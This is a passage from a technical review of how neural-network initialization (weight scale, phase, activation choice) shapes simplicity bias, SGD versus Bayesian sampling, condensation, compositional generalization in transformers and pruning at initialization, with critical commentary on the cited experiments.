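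They don't relate these results to the phase diagram, but one can for tanh. They drew weights uniformly between −s and s, where s is a standard initialization range multiplied by a factor α. Between layers of equal width N, the weight variance is then α²/N, so α equals σ_w. They drew biases uniformly between −1 and 1, giving a variance of 1/3, which puts the edge of chaos for tanh at an α of about 1.6. The default network, with α = 1, is therefore in the ordered phase, and a network with α above about 1.6 is in the chaotic phase. This agrees with the rise in complexity they found.

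Other components weakened or removed this dependence. When Teney and Hartmann put layer normalization before each activation function, complexity no longer varied with weight size, whichever function they used. This fits the earlier calculation that normalization cancels the scale of the weights. Residual connections kept complexity near its lowest level at every depth. Gating, in which one part of a layer multiplies another, instead made complexity increase with depth and weight size, even in ReLU networks.

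Architecture can also remove the preference for low frequencies. Teney and Hartmann built a network with a single layer of sine waves whose random weights give every frequency the same expected strength, so the functions it computes with those weights look like white noise. Gradient descent can train the network, but they found it practically useless.

To see whether transformers behave in the same way, they generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from GPT-2 models with random weights. The sequences were relatively compressible. Replacing the usual GELU with ReLU made them simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. Increasing the scaling factor inside layer normalization also raised complexity. This factor sets the size of the signal that reaches the activation function, as σ_w does in a plain network. A transformer's initial weight variance alone therefore gives little basis for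 estimating its simplicity bias.

Low complexity isn't always an advantage. Teney and Hartmann showed this by training networks on modular addition. ReLU networks fitted every version of the task but generalized only on the lowest-frequency one. Some networks with other activation functions generalized on every version when a constant multiplier in front of the activation function had the right value. Harder versions needed a larger multiplier. Some activation functions failed with any multiplier, so matching the target's complexity was not sufficient.

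In a second task, the label depended on both a handwritten digit and a coloured band beside it. Networks with a small multiplier relied on the colour, the simpler cue. Networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine activations recognized the digit best at an intermediate multiplier. A bias toward simplicity can thus make a network rely on the wrong feature even when it fits the training data.

The multiplier stays fixed throughout training, while gradient descent can change the size of the weights. These two experiments therefore show that the architecture affects the learned function, but they don't isolate the effect of the initial weight variance. Teney and Hartmann also started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture biased toward simple ones, and the trained network's solution was not complex. They conclude that the architecture influences complexity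 both before and after training, and that complexity at initialization does not itself cause the complexity of the solution.

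## How much of the initial bias survives training

In the seven-bit experiments, tanh networks that started deep in the chaotic phase learned more complex functions than those that started at the edge. The proposed explanation is that random networks favour simple functions, and that gradient descent finds each function that fits the data about as often as random sampling would. The second claim is disputed, but if both hold, anything that changes the prior P(f) also changes the trained network.

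### Gradient descent as a sampler

Random sampling here means drawing networks from the initial distribution and keeping only those that classify every training example correctly. If S is the training set and f is a function that fits it, the probability that a network kept in this way computes f is

P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule, hence the B. Suppose that only three functions fit the data and that their prior probabilities are 0.004, 0.0009 and 0.0001. Random sampling then returns them 80%, 18% and 2% of the time, in the same proportions as the prior.

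Gradient descent has its own distribution, P_SGD(f|S), the probability that training from a random start ends at f. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated both distributions for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on two-class tasks, including classifying images and film reviews. They identified each function by the labels it gave to a test set, so 100 test images would allow 2¹⁰⁰ functions. For each task they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped each one when it first fitted all the training data, and counted how often each function appeared. Random networks almost never fit a realistic training set, so the team calculated P_B from the infinite-width Gaussian process instead of by sampling.

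The two probabilities agreed well, including for Adam and other optimizers that adapt the step size of each weight. P_B varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude between functions. Training mostly found the tiny fraction of functions with high P_B, and these also made few test errors. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior is the main reason networks generalize, and that batch size, learning rate and choice of optimizer have smaller effects.

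A second-order effect can still matter a great deal when probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude. If random sampling found the best function 5% of the time and SGD found it 50% of the time, the two probabilities would differ by only one order of magnitude, but the average test accuracies of the two methods could be far apart.

### Guess and check

Chiang and colleagues tested the same idea without Gaussian processes. They proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that most of the weight space that fits the training data, by a wide margin, also generalizes well. SGD would then find solutions that generalize because most solutions do. Their method, guess and check, draws random networks until one fits the training data. It works only with very small training sets, because a network that labelled n two-class examples at random would fit them all with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1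 in 65,536 for 16 examples and about 1 in 4 billion for 32.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network with ReLU activations. One experiment used 16 MNIST training images of the digits 0 and 7 and collected 2,000 networks that fit them for each method. When every weight was drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for random sampling. With He initialization, SGD's average rose to 96.3%.

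The original weights were too large for SGD to work properly. They produced large outputs, so the loss was close to zero as soon as the network classified all 16 images correctly, and the gradients almost vanished. Training stopped while some images were still very close to the boundary between the classes. Random sampling was unaffected, because the prior P(f) of a ReLU network like this one doesn't depend on the weight scale.

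Even so, the trained networks' error rate fell from 16.4% to 3.7%. As in the seven-bit experiments with squared error, the initial weight scale affected trained ReLU networks without changing their prior.

Peleg and Hein also varied the networks' width and depth. Increasing the width improved the networks trained with SGD but hardly changed the randomly sampled ones, so Peleg and Hein attribute the improvement to SGD. Increasing the depth made both kinds generalize worse, which they attribute to the architecture.

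They object that the Gaussian-process estimate of P_B requires infinite width and does not apply to practical networks. But in their own experiments, SGD's advantage over random sampling grew with width, so finite width alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The amount of training data is a more plausible explanation.

### Larger training sets

Methods from statistical physics can estimate how common a kind of network is without waiting for one to turn up by chance. They measure entropy, the logarithm of the volume that a set of networks occupies in weight space. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one of these methods to small fully connected networks separating points on spirals. Among the networks that fit the training data, the most common had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth.

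*High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), by Yang, Zhang, Shang and Zhang, extended this approach to a wider range of tasks with far more training data than guess and check allows. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), by Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, the most common low-loss networks in many of these tasks generalized at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the effect disappeared when the network was wide enough.

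To find out whether the amount of data explains these conflicting results, Pakman and colleagues studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, so that the number of possible networks is finite. Their base model has 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. Let g(A, Q) be the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates g with a random walk:

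1. Flip a few weights and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimate of g.
3. Multiply the estimate of g for the resulting accuracies by a factor greater than 1.

The third step makes the walk less likely to return to accuracies it has already visited often. Once it visits all accuracies about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true counts. The algorithm then refines them by repeating the process with a smaller factor. If networks with 70% test accuracy are a million times more common than those with 80%, the walk visits both equally often only when its estimate for the first is a million times larger. The algorithm can therefore measure ratios that direct sampling would almost never reveal. The longest run took 645 hours.

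A network sampled at random from those that fit every training image would nearly always have close to the same test accuracy. The table compares this typical accuracy with the accuracy from full-batch gradient training for the base model on MNIST.

| Training images | Random sampling | Gradient training | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
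| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

Pakman and colleagues tested three architectures on two datasets, with both full-batch and minibatch training. The advantage of gradient training was smaller at 600 images than at 30 in all twelve comparisons, although in four of them it grew slightly or moderately between 300 and 600. They conclude that this advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would reconcile the earlier results.

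This is plausible, but a shrinking gap in percentage points doesn't mean that the two methods are converging. In the table, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient training when there are 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many when there are 600. The gap shrinks partly because both methods make fewer errors. Even 600 images is a very small training set, and because the weights have a fixed size, the experiment doesn't test what happens when the weight variance changes.

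Sampling and training can produce different networks even when both reach the same accuracy. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic, some sampled for high entropy and others trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. After both kinds memorized new, noisy data, the sampled networks still had about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones had fallen to about 75%.

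### Initialization memory

The sampling experiments test whether training follows a given prior. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, instead measure how much a trained network still depends on the scale of its initial weights. They call this dependence initialization memory. They train networks from several values of σ_w, average test accuracy over random starts at each value, and subtract the lowest average from the highest.

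Their main experiment used ResNet-9, a nine-layer residual network with batch normalization, on CIFAR-10. They trained 6,250 networks, with ten random starts for each combination of 25 values of σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimizers and five batch sizes. Each network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) with an initial learning rate of 0.001. For each run they reported the test accuracy of the version with the lowest validation loss.

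With plain SGD and a batch size of 128, the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale. But their test accuracy fell from 85.0% at σ_w = 0.1 to 58.6% at σ_w = 2.5, a spread of 26.5 points before rounding. With Adam the spread was 4.3 points. The table shows the spread for each training recipe.

| Recipe at batch size 128 | Spread in points |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
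| The same for 5,000 epochs | about 26 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, L2 penalty 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Well-tuned SGD | 0.0 |

An L2 penalty adds the squared size of the weights to the loss, which pulls them toward zero. The well-tuned recipe combined a weaker L2 penalty with a learning rate of 0.1, momentum and randomly altered copies of the training images. It reached 94.2% from both σ_w = 0.1 and σ_w = 2.5, the only two scales Das and colleagues tested with it.

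The 5,000-epoch run tested whether SGD merely needed more time. Training almost 17 times longer hardly changed the spread, which fell only from 22.8 to 21.9 points at a batch size of 16. The run is a limited control, however, because it used a constant learning rate and one random start per scale.

The size of the trained weights followed a similar pattern. With SGD at the low learning rate, networks that started with larger weights also ended with larger weights, while Adam brought them all to a similar size. In deeper networks, large initial weights interfered with training. A 56-layer network that started at σ_w = 2.5 fitted only about 61% of the training images with SGD.

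### Forgetting timescales

Das and colleagues explain the differences between recipes with a network that has only two weights, a and b, and outputs their product. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to ab, then the gradients of the two weights are gb and ga. One step of gradient descent at learning rate η gives

a′ = a − ηgb and b′ = b − ηga.

When we square both and subtract, the terms proportional to η cancel:

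a′² − b′² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²g²).

With infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes. If the target product is 1 and training starts from a = 1 and b = 6, it ends near a = 0.17 and b = 5.9, although a = b = 1 would fit just as well. The final weights depend on the starting weights no matter how long training continues.

With steps of finite size, this dependence fades at a rate proportional to η². In full-batch training, g falls to zero as the network fits the data, which halts the process. In SGD, the gradient keeps fluctuating because each batch is different, with a variance proportional to 1/B for batches of B examples. The accumulated effect is therefore proportional to

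T_SGD = (1/B) Σ η²,

where the sum runs over all training steps. An L2 penalty of strength λ works faster. In the version Das and colleagues analyze, it contributes a factor of 1 − ηλ to each weight at every step, so a² − b² shrinks on the timescale T_L2 = λ Σ η. Adam scales the gradients of a and b by different amounts, so the terms proportional to η no longer cancel, and its timescale is T_adapt = Σ η.

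These formulas explain why 5,000 epochs made so little difference. If we ignore changes in the learning rate, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001 give a T_SGD of about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. With a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, T_SGD reaches 4.7 after 300 epochs, and the spread is 9.7 points. The first settings would need about 1.9 million epochs to reach the same T_SGD.

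The L2 timescale behaves similarly. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01, a penalty of 0.001 gives a T_L2 of 0.94 and a spread of 17.4 points. Increasing the penalty to 0.005 raises T_L2 to 4.7 and reduces the spread to 0.9 points.

Das and colleagues also plotted how strongly validation accuracy depended on σ_w during training. When they measured training time in these timescales instead of epochs, the curves for different batch sizes roughly coincided. They prove the formulas only for linear networks and offer them as a way to organize the ResNet results.

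### What the scale changes in these networks

In a plain tanh network, σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 would normally cover both the ordered and the chaotic phase. Here, batch normalization cancels the scale of the weights in every layer it follows, which is usually every layer except the output layer. The networks therefore compute almost the same function before training at every σ_w, so the sweep hardly changes the initial prior over functions and doesn't move the networks between phases.

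In a normalized layer, σ_w changes the effective learning rate, which is proportional to η/σ_w². Increasing σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 reduces this rate by a factor of 625 at the start of training. Das and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix on related work that rescaling the weights barely changes the function but changes the optimization. However, they did not run an experiment that held the effective learning rate constant.

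Their results for SGD without an L2 penalty allow a rough check. The two rows in each pair below have similar effective learning rates but very different σ_w.

| η | σ_w | η/σ_w² | Test accuracy, batch 128 | Test accuracy, batch 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 85.0% | 88.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 84.8% | 81.1% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 82.8% | 87.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.03 | 81.7% | 82.0% |
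| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.004 | 72.7% | 80.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.003 | 67.8% | 80.9% |

At a batch size of 128, the first two pairs differ by about a point or less and the third by about five. At a batch size of 16, the pattern fails for η = 0.1, but those networks also trained badly, fitting only 91% of the training images on average. Although some of these figures come from a single random start, they suggest that the learning rate causes much of the 26.5-point spread. If so, an L2 penalty might remove the spread just by shrinking large weights until the effective learning rate recovers.

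Das and colleagues conclude more broadly that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not from the initial prior. Their experiment can't establish this, because all the networks started with nearly the same prior. It does show that, depending on the training recipe, the initial weight scale can have a very large effect on the trained network or no detectable effect. For a normalized network trained with a standard recipe, the initial scale is therefore probably a poor predictor of test accuracy.

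One could test whether a difference between phases survives by starting tanh networks without normalization in each phase and training them with the recipes that removed the spread here. The seven-bit experiments started networks with different priors but stopped training at the first perfect fit, before most of this forgetting could happen.

Networks that reach equal accuracy can also retain traces of their initial weights. Das and colleagues cite work in which language models kept a recognizable fingerprint of the random seed used to train them.

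### Changing the activation function

Training can overwrite the initial weights, but it normally doesn't change the activation function. A bias that comes from the activation function therefore acts throughout training, not only at initialization. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by designing activation functions for particular tasks.

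They represented each activation function as a curve through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the curve held fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. Because the weights were new each time, the curve could not adapt to just one random draw. To measure the complexity of a trained network, they moved along straight lines between training examples and added up the rises and falls in the output.

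For image classification, the new functions hardly improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it found a smooth curve much like GELU. When it started from a flat line, it found wave-like curves that worked about as well. But when the same networks predicted the class number as a quantity, the new functions did clearly better, and the more accurate networks were also more complex.

The differences were larger on algorithmic tasks such as modular addition. Across 22 such tasks, a single activation function learned from all of them reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. On 16 tabular datasets, learned activation functions closed the gap between ordinary neural networks and decision trees. The best level of complexity varied across datasets.

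Some improvement was expected, since the outer loop selected for accuracy on held-out data. The more informative results are that image classification gained so little and that gains elsewhere usually came with greater complexity. But complexity isn't the whole explanation, because on one dataset of house numbers, networks with different activation functions had different accuracies at the same measured complexity.

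Teney and colleagues also made random changes to the weights of networks trained on tabular data. After these changes, networks with the best architecture computed much more complex functions than the ReLU network did. Complex functions were therefore more common in the weight space around the trained solution, which means the architecture's bias was still present after training. This supports Teney and Hartmann's earlier conclusion about the role of the architecture.

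Which features a network relies on depends on how long it trains as well as on its activation function. In one task, each image combined a handwritten digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, and either part was enough to predict the label during training. ReLU networks relied on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function shifted the network toward the photograph, but with enough training it still came to rely mainly on the digit.

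Such biases are harder to measure in large models. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, point out that a measure based on changes in the output can mistake a simple function with large outputs for a complex one. For example, doubling every output of a network doubles the total of its rises and falls. They instead divided a network's sensitivity to coarse patterns in an image by its sensitivity to fine detail, so a higher ratio indicates a stronger simplicity bias.

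Chang and colleagues tested both measures on CLIP models, which match images with text. In a 50-layer CLIP network, they replaced the ReLUs with increasingly smooth activation functions and then fine-tuned the model. The ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42, while the earlier measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. They replaced the ReLUs after pretraining, so the stronger bias toward coarse patterns did not come from a different random initialization.

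## Initialization scale and the structure of the learned solution

The evidence about trained networks has so far mostly concerned their outputs, but two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways. Experiments with small transformers suggest that the size of the initial weights affects which of these ways a network learns. But these experiments mostly compare initial weights of the standard size with much smaller ones, which is different from comparing networks on either side of the edge of chaos.

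### Condensation

When training starts from very small weights, the neurons in a layer tend to form a few groups whose members respond to inputs in nearly the same way. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) call this condensation in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*. They usually measure it by the cosine similarity between two neurons' incoming weights, which is 1 if the weights point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

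A condensed layer acts like a narrower one. Suppose that two ReLU neurons have incoming weights w and 3w and outgoing weights a and b. Their joint contribution is

a ReLU(w·x) + b ReLU(3w·x) = (a + 3b) ReLU(w·x),

so a single neuron could replace them. If 1,000 ReLU neurons without biases form five such groups, the layer computes nothing that five neurons could not. For tanh the replacement is only approximate.

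A network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons shows why small weights have this effect. Its output is Σ_k a_k tanh(w_k·x). While the weights are tiny, tanh(z) is close to z and the output is close to zero, so the error on training example i is about −y_i, where y_i is the target. Let v be the average of y_i x_i over the training examples. With squared error, gradient descent then changes each neuron's weights at the rates

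dw_k/dt = a_k v and da_k/dt = w_k·v.

The vector v is the same for every neuron. The part of w_k along v grows exponentially, while the rest does not change. If the growing part increases a thousandfold before the network starts to fit the data, nearly all the neurons end up pointing along v or directly against it. A network with larger initial weights can fit the data before its neurons lose their original directions.

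This agrees with experiments that Xu and colleagues describe, in which tanh neurons gathered along one pair of opposite directions early in training. As training continues, the number of groups usually grows, and the network can fit more complicated functions. In an extreme case, the 32 filters of a convolutional layer started from weights of around 10⁻⁸. After training on MNIST, they pointed in two opposite directions, and the network still reached 97.6% test accuracy.

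Condensation is a matter of degree, and small initial weights aren't its only cause. Xu and colleagues report that dropout produces it even when the initial weights are of ordinary size, and that training is then faster. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the last convolutional layer had clearly condensed but the first had not.

### Composing rules or memorizing pairs

In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested whether initial weights affect how a transformer solves a task. They set the standard deviation of each weight to d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer and γ is the initialization rate. A larger γ means smaller weights, and γ = 0.5 is the usual choice.

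Each training example is a sequence of nine tokens. Two neighbouring tokens, the anchors, stand for arithmetic operations, and the network has to apply them in order to the number just before them. The other tokens are irrelevant. Anchor 1 adds 5, anchor 2 adds 1, anchor 3 subtracts 2 and anchor 4 subtracts 8, so the correct answer for a sequence containing "23, 1, 2" is 29.

Of the 16 possible pairs of anchors, 14 follow these rules in the training data. The pair (3, 4) has a false rule, subtracting 6 instead of 10, and the pair (4, 3) never appears. The trained network's answer to "50, 4, 3" shows what it has learned. It answers 40 if it composes the two operations and 44 if it treats (4, 3) as the same pair as (3, 4).

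Networks with small initial weights composed the operations, while those with larger weights copied the false rule. Deep networks with still larger weights often failed even on pairs they had seen. Zhang and colleagues found the same trend in GPT-2. For each setting of the single-head transformers, they tried nine learning rates and kept the highest accuracy for each of the two answers, so the results show which solutions a network can reach with a favourable learning rate, but not how often it reaches them.

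They explain the trend by the number of rules each solution needs. Composing requires four rules, one for each anchor. A network that ignores the order of the anchors needs ten, one for each unordered pair. One that memorizes every combination of number and pair needs up to 1,200 separate answers. A network that starts from small weights becomes more complex gradually and can stop at the first solution that fits.

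The networks also differed internally. In a two-layer transformer with γ = 0.5, the first layer combined the two anchors and the second added the number. With γ = 0.8, the first layer brought the number to each anchor separately, and the second combined the results. The γ = 0.8 network produced nearly parallel internal vectors for "36, 3, 3" and "30, 2, 2", which both give 32, while the γ = 0.5 network produced dissimilar vectors for sequences with the same answer. The query weights in the first layer had condensed at γ = 0.8 but not at γ = 0.5.

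This is good evidence that the initial scale can affect a network's internal method. But "memorizing" is a loose description of the γ = 0.5 solution. Additions can be done in any order, so (1, 2) and (2, 1) have the same effect, as do all the other swapped pairs in the training data. A network that extends this pattern to (4, 3) is also generalizing, although from a different regularity.

A follow-up paper, *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), avoided this ambiguity by leaving out both orders of the pair. The team trained GPT-2 models with the weight decay (a pull of the weights toward zero) fixed at 0.01. As γ increased, the models first failed on all new examples, then succeeded only on those with familiar pairs, and finally succeeded on the missing pairs too. The last stage often required initial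 weights much smaller than the default.

At γ = 0.5, raising the learning rate or the weight decay also led transformers to compose, so the initial weights are not the only influence. In the 2024 paper's tests on more language-like tasks, Zhang and colleagues changed γ and the weight decay together, so these tests can't isolate the effect of initialization. One test used COGS, a dataset for turning sentences into logical forms. The two settings differed substantially in accuracy on new sentence patterns, even though both exceeded 99% on familiar ones.

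### Why small weights favour some tasks

Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025), in *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, looked for the cause in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. They trained a two-layer transformer on a mix of two tasks. In one, anchors 11 to 20 added their own value to a number between 21 and 120. In the other, anchors 1 to 10 had random answers, which the network could only memorize. At γ = 0.3, the network learned both tasks at nearly the same rate and did not generalize to pairs of adding anchors left out of training. At γ = 0.8, it learned to add much sooner than it memorized the random answers, and it generalized to those pairs.

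When the initial weights are very small, the first updates to a token's embedding depend almost entirely on the answers to the sequences that contain it. The average answer is about 97 for sequences containing anchor 11 and about 106 for those containing anchor 20, so gradient descent pushes the two embeddings in different directions. Every memory anchor has the same distribution of answers, with an average of 70.5, so their embeddings all move the same way and are hard for the network to distinguish.

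As a control, Yao and colleagues built a second memorization task in which the range of the random answers depended on the anchors. The network learned it much faster than the first, which suggests that small weights favour any task in which individual tokens carry information about the answer. Addition has this property, but so do some tasks that require no reasoning.

In another experiment, GPT-2 was trained on a mixture of logic puzzles and children's stories, and its loss fell faster on the puzzles. The embeddings of the puzzle tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.53 for the story tokens, as the explanation predicts. However, the puzzles are probably also more repetitive than the stories, which could make them easier to predict under any initialization.

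### When the choice is made

In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) tested whether the initial weights alone determine the solution by changing when weight decay was active during training. Each of the task's eight anchors rearranged 16 symbols in a random but fixed way. Ali trained small two-layer transformers on 45 of the 64 pairs of anchors and tested them on the other 19. All the networks in the following table started with σ_w = 0.8 and trained for 20,000 steps.

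| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| 100 to 5,100 | 61% |
| 400 to 5,400 | 93% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |
| All, at a quarter of the strength | 91% |

The same initial scale led to accuracies between 15% and 93%, so the scale didn't determine the outcome. Ali concludes that the network settles into either memorizing or composing within a sharply bounded window, and that weight decay at the very start of training has no effect.

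The evidence for the sharp boundary is weaker than it looks, because moving the window by 400 steps removes weight decay from the first 400 steps and adds it between steps 5,000 and 5,400. Either change could have caused the jump from 15% to 93%. The late window also raised accuracy to 74%, so many networks could still change their solution after 15,000 steps without weight decay.

Ali's results also complicate the advice to start small. With weight decay in a favourable window, all 12 networks that started at σ_w = 1.1 exceeded 50% accuracy on unseen pairs, and they averaged 97%. At σ_w = 0.5, only 8 of 12 did, and the average was 64%. At this network's width of 64, these scales correspond to γ of about 0.48 and 0.67, where the larger γ means smaller initial weights.

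Ali proposes an explanation using a simplified linear model. Composing uses the product of two weight matrices, and the gradient of each is proportional to the other. The composing part of the network therefore grows at a rate proportional to σ_w², while the memorizing part's growth rate doesn't depend on σ_w. At σ_w = 0.5, composing would develop about a fifth as fast as at 1.1. But this argument suggests that small weights should generally favour memorizing, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues found, so it can't be a complete explanation. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement, because random rearrangements have no numerical order for the embeddings to capture.

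More condensation wasn't always better either. Ali measured condensation in the value matrices by the ratio (Σ s_i)² / Σ s_i², where s_i are the singular values. The ratio is 1 if a single direction dominates, 64 if all directions are equal, and about 46 for a random Gaussian matrix of this size. Without weight decay, the ratio averaged 42 a fifth of the way through training, and the final accuracy on unseen pairs was 14%. The corresponding figures were 32 and 93% at the best weight decay strength, and 22 and 11% at the highest.

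The effect of timing may be specific to this kind of task. On modular addition, constant weight decay led to generalization about five times sooner than weight decay applied only during a window of training. On SCAN, a dataset of simple commands, no schedule produced any fully correct test sequences.

### Initialization rate and phase

At a single width, γ is just another way of writing σ_w. Since σ_w² is the width times the variance of each weight,

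σ_w² = d × d^(−2γ) = d^(1−2γ).

The two descriptions differ when the width changes, as the following values of σ_w² show.

| Width | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 1 | 0.063 |
| 400 | 11 | 1 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 1 | 0.004 |

Mean-field theory keeps σ_w² fixed as the width grows, so ordered, critical and chaotic networks all have γ = 0.5. With any other γ, σ_w² goes to zero or infinity. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping γ fixed when enlarging a network, because in their theory γ determines whether a wide network condenses or stays in the kernel regime. They use the term "phase diagram" for this distinction rather than for the one between order and chaos.

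In a plain tanh network of width 400 without biases, γ = 0.8 would be deep in the ordered phase, with a χ₁ of about 0.03, so signals and gradients would almost vanish within a few layers. The transformers could train from such weights because they had skip connections and normalization.

These components also change the effect of small weights. Under the earlier rule for rank collapse, tokens become alike more slowly when s is small. For the dimensions that Zhang and colleagues used, s is about 1 at γ = 0.5 and about 0.001 at γ = 0.8. Smaller weights therefore keep the tokens in an untrained transformer more distinct, whereas in a plain network with biases they make different inputs more alike. The composite-function results therefore don't show whether an ordered, critical or chaotic start leads to a better-structured solution.

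A joint experiment could use a plain tanh network. Yao and colleagues found the same bias toward addition in a fully connected network with one hidden layer after removing the irrelevant tokens, so the task doesn't need attention. A deeper version would have an edge of chaos. At σ_w² = 1.76, raising the bias variance from 0 to 0.2 would move the network from the chaotic phase through the edge to the ordered phase without changing the weights.

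The experiment would also have to vary σ_w² along the edge, which changes the size of the weights while keeping χ₁ at 1. It would need to compare several widths, both at fixed σ_w² and at fixed γ. It would also need to vary the output scale, which affects whether the network learns features, and the learning rate, weight decay and length of training, which affect initialization memory. It should compare networks that are equally accurate on familiar pairs, examining both their internal representations and their answers to unseen pairs.

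### Pruning at initialization

The initial phase does have a direct effect on a network's final structure when someone removes weights before training. Pruning deletes weights to save memory and computation, usually after training. Hayou, Ton and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pruning at Initialization*, studied methods that prune the random network instead. These methods pass one batch of data through the network and give each weight W the score

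|W × ∂loss/∂W|,

which estimates how much the loss would change if W were zero. They rank all the weights in the network together, delete those with the lowest scores and train the rest. The deleted weights stay at zero throughout training.

The initial weights have the same typical size in every layer of equal width, so scores differ between layers mainly because the gradients differ. In the ordered phase, gradients shrink as they propagate back from the output, so a single cutoff for the whole network removes mostly weights near the input. In the chaotic phase, scores are largest near the input, so the cutoff removes the most weights from layers near the output. On the edge of chaos, the typical score is about the same in every layer.

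If pruning deletes all of a layer's weights, its neurons output only their biases, and the network gives the same answer for every image. Training can't repair this because the deleted weights never come back. In a simulated network in the ordered phase, with 100 layers of 100 neurons, deleting about 22% of the weights was enough to empty a layer. In a network of the same size on the edge of chaos, deleting 70% left the remaining weights evenly spread, while in a chaotic one it emptied several layers.

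Pruning also moves a network off the edge, because deleting weights lowers the effective weight variance. A tanh network with σ_b² = 0.05 is on the edge at σ_w² = 1.76. If the deleted weights account for 15% of the total squared weight, the effective σ_w² drops to about 1.5 and the depth scale falls from infinity to about 16 layers. Hayou and colleagues correct this by multiplying the surviving weights in each layer by a constant that returns the network to the edge. The table shows MNIST test accuracy for convolutional networks with half their weights pruned.

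| Initialization | 10 layers | 50 layers | 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered phase | 98.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Edge of chaos | 98.2% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| Edge of chaos, rescaled after pruning | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.2% |

An accuracy of 10% is chance. Deep ordered networks can be hard to train even with all their weights, so this table alone doesn't show that pruning caused the failures in the first row. A second experiment, with fully connected tanh networks, varied the fraction of deleted weights. In the ordered phase, networks with more than 60 layers became untrainable when more than 40% of their weights were deleted. Hayou and colleagues attribute this to a layer losing all its weights.

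Residual networks are an exception. Hayou and colleagues prove that in ReLU networks with skip connections, the scores in different layers stay comparable for every σ_w, so protecting a layer requires no special initialization. The scores still grow exponentially with the network's depth, which makes pruning results less predictable. Dividing each block's output by the square root of the number of blocks prevents this growth. With 99.5% of the weights deleted, a 104-layer network with this change reached 87% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the standard version averaged 34% and varied widely between runs.

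In plain networks, the phase affects the final structure only because the pruning rule compares gradients across layers. A rule that deleted the same fraction of weights from every layer could not empty any layer, whatever the phase.

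## What initialization theory offers interpretability

Interpretability research looks for the features that a trained network represents, such as whether a sentence is in French, and for the mechanisms that turn those features into an output. A theory of random networks could help by predicting which trained networks will be easier to interpret, or by describing an untrained network, which analysts could use as a baseline for identifying what training added.

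### Predicting interpretability from the initial phase

None of the initialization studies discussed so far trained networks initialized in different phases and then measured how interpretable they were. Zhang and colleagues came closest, finding that transformers with different initial weight scales solved the same task by different internal methods. But those transformers have no boundary between order and chaos, so there is no direct evidence on whether a network's initial phase affects its interpretability after training.

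The theory makes a firm prediction about trained networks only in the kernel regime, where the correlation map still gives the similarity between any two inputs' representations after training. This prediction is of limited use for interpretability, because the hidden layers in that regime learn almost nothing, and any feature an analyst finds in them comes from the input and the random initial weights.

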